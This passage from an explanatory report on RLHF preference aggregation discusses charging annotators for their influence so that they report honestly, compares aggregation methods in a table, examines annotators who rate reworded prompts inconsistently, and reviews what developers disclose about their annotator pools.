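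Park and colleagues instead charge annotators for their influence. Annotators report a probability for each response, such as 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B. The system combines the reports and charges each person for how much their report worsens the result for everyone else. One version takes the geometric mean of the reports. If the reports equal Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, this amounts to averaging utilities, so honest reports lead to the target policy.

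The charge removes Ann's reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues measure dissatisfaction by a distance, such as KL divergence, between a person's own probabilities and the combined ones. When Ann reports her true preference of 1, her dissatisfaction is 0.27 and her charge is 0.22. If she reports a preference of 5, her dissatisfaction falls to 0.02 but her charge rises to 1.29.

The table compares the methods in Population 2 when everyone acts in their own interest. The less preferred response again counts as zero. The last row uses $\beta=0.2$ and does not subtract the charges.

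| Method | Probability of A | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always the response with the higher average | 0% | 1.01 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.88 |
| Random dictatorship | 74% | 0.81 |
| Majority vote on each question | 100% | 0.74 |
| Median learner with unlimited data | 100% | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean with charges | 21% | 0.95 |

Of the methods that reward honesty, only the charges do better than a coin toss here, but they are also the hardest to implement. Someone has to collect money from annotators, and Park and colleagues suggest a government agency with the power to tax or a company that adjusts what it pays. The method also assumes that a unit of dissatisfaction is worth the same amount of money to everyone, which brings back the problem of the low-income applicants. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that payment schemes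 mostly cover a single round of feedback, while people who return repeatedly have more room to misreport to gain later influence.

Developers could pay annotators for honest answers without charging them for influence over the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to elicit honest opinions even when nobody can check the answers. These methods suit annotators who are careless or indifferent, but someone who cares enough about the model may forgo the bonus and answer dishonestly to influence it.

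### Preferences that change with wording or repetition

An honest annotator may still have no fixed utility function to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items in PRISM that the same person had scored. In 136 of those pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17 percent of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

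The evidence on wording is limited to 100 annotators and three pairs of equivalent prompts. Ratings on a 100-point scale may also be less stable than choices. Nearly a quarter of the questions in Wojtowicz and colleagues' kidney data were repeats, and people answered these differently only 6.9 percent of the time, which ordinary Bradley–Terry errors could explain. No model of an individual could predict more than 93.1 percent of those answers, and the better of two fitted models predicted 92.5 percent. A utility function can therefore be almost fully known when the options are simple and differ in a few clear respects, but chatbot responses to controversial questions are a much harder case.

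When preferences do shift with wording, a single person's answers can conflict, which distorts estimates just as disagreement between people does. Suppose someone prefers A by 2 under one wording and B by 1 under another, and sees each half the time. They pick A in 57.5 percent of cases, as someone with a steady preference of 0.30 for A would, although their average preference is 0.50. More answers would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 0.50. Even 0.50 may not be the right target, because the data don't show which wording, if either, brings out what the person really wants.

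In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so dropping them would make the model stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for it in advance. They acknowledge that checking every answer would cost too much and suggest repeating a small subset. In the budget above, repeating 5,000 comparisons would cost $2,500 and measure the rate of changed answers to within about 1.5 percentage points.

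### What developers record and disclose

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) observes that technical reports often explain only partly, or not at all, why developers chose their annotators and how they combined the answers. He argues that the right choices depend on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the designers, it makes sense to test them against the designers' own answers and treat disagreement as error. If they represent the public, they should be a random or representative sample, and low agreement doesn't indicate poor work.

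Aiming for a population's average utility means viewing annotators as its representatives, but common practice fits the view of them as stand-ins. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers. It reported who they were, based on a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered, but the survey was anonymous, so the answers cannot be matched to anyone's labels. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as current practice to train reward models on the majority label and to filter out or give less weight to items on which annotators disagree. Those items contain the most information about how preferences differ.

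The public datasets PRISM, Community Alignment and MultiPref record which answers came from the same person, whereas HH-RLHF contains only the chosen and the rejected text. Ordinary training gives someone with 400 answers eight times the influence of someone with 50, so developers assign weights to people whether they mean to or not, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out. Without identifiers, nobody can tell how much each person contributed. Even a random identifier for each annotator lets a developer count them all equally.
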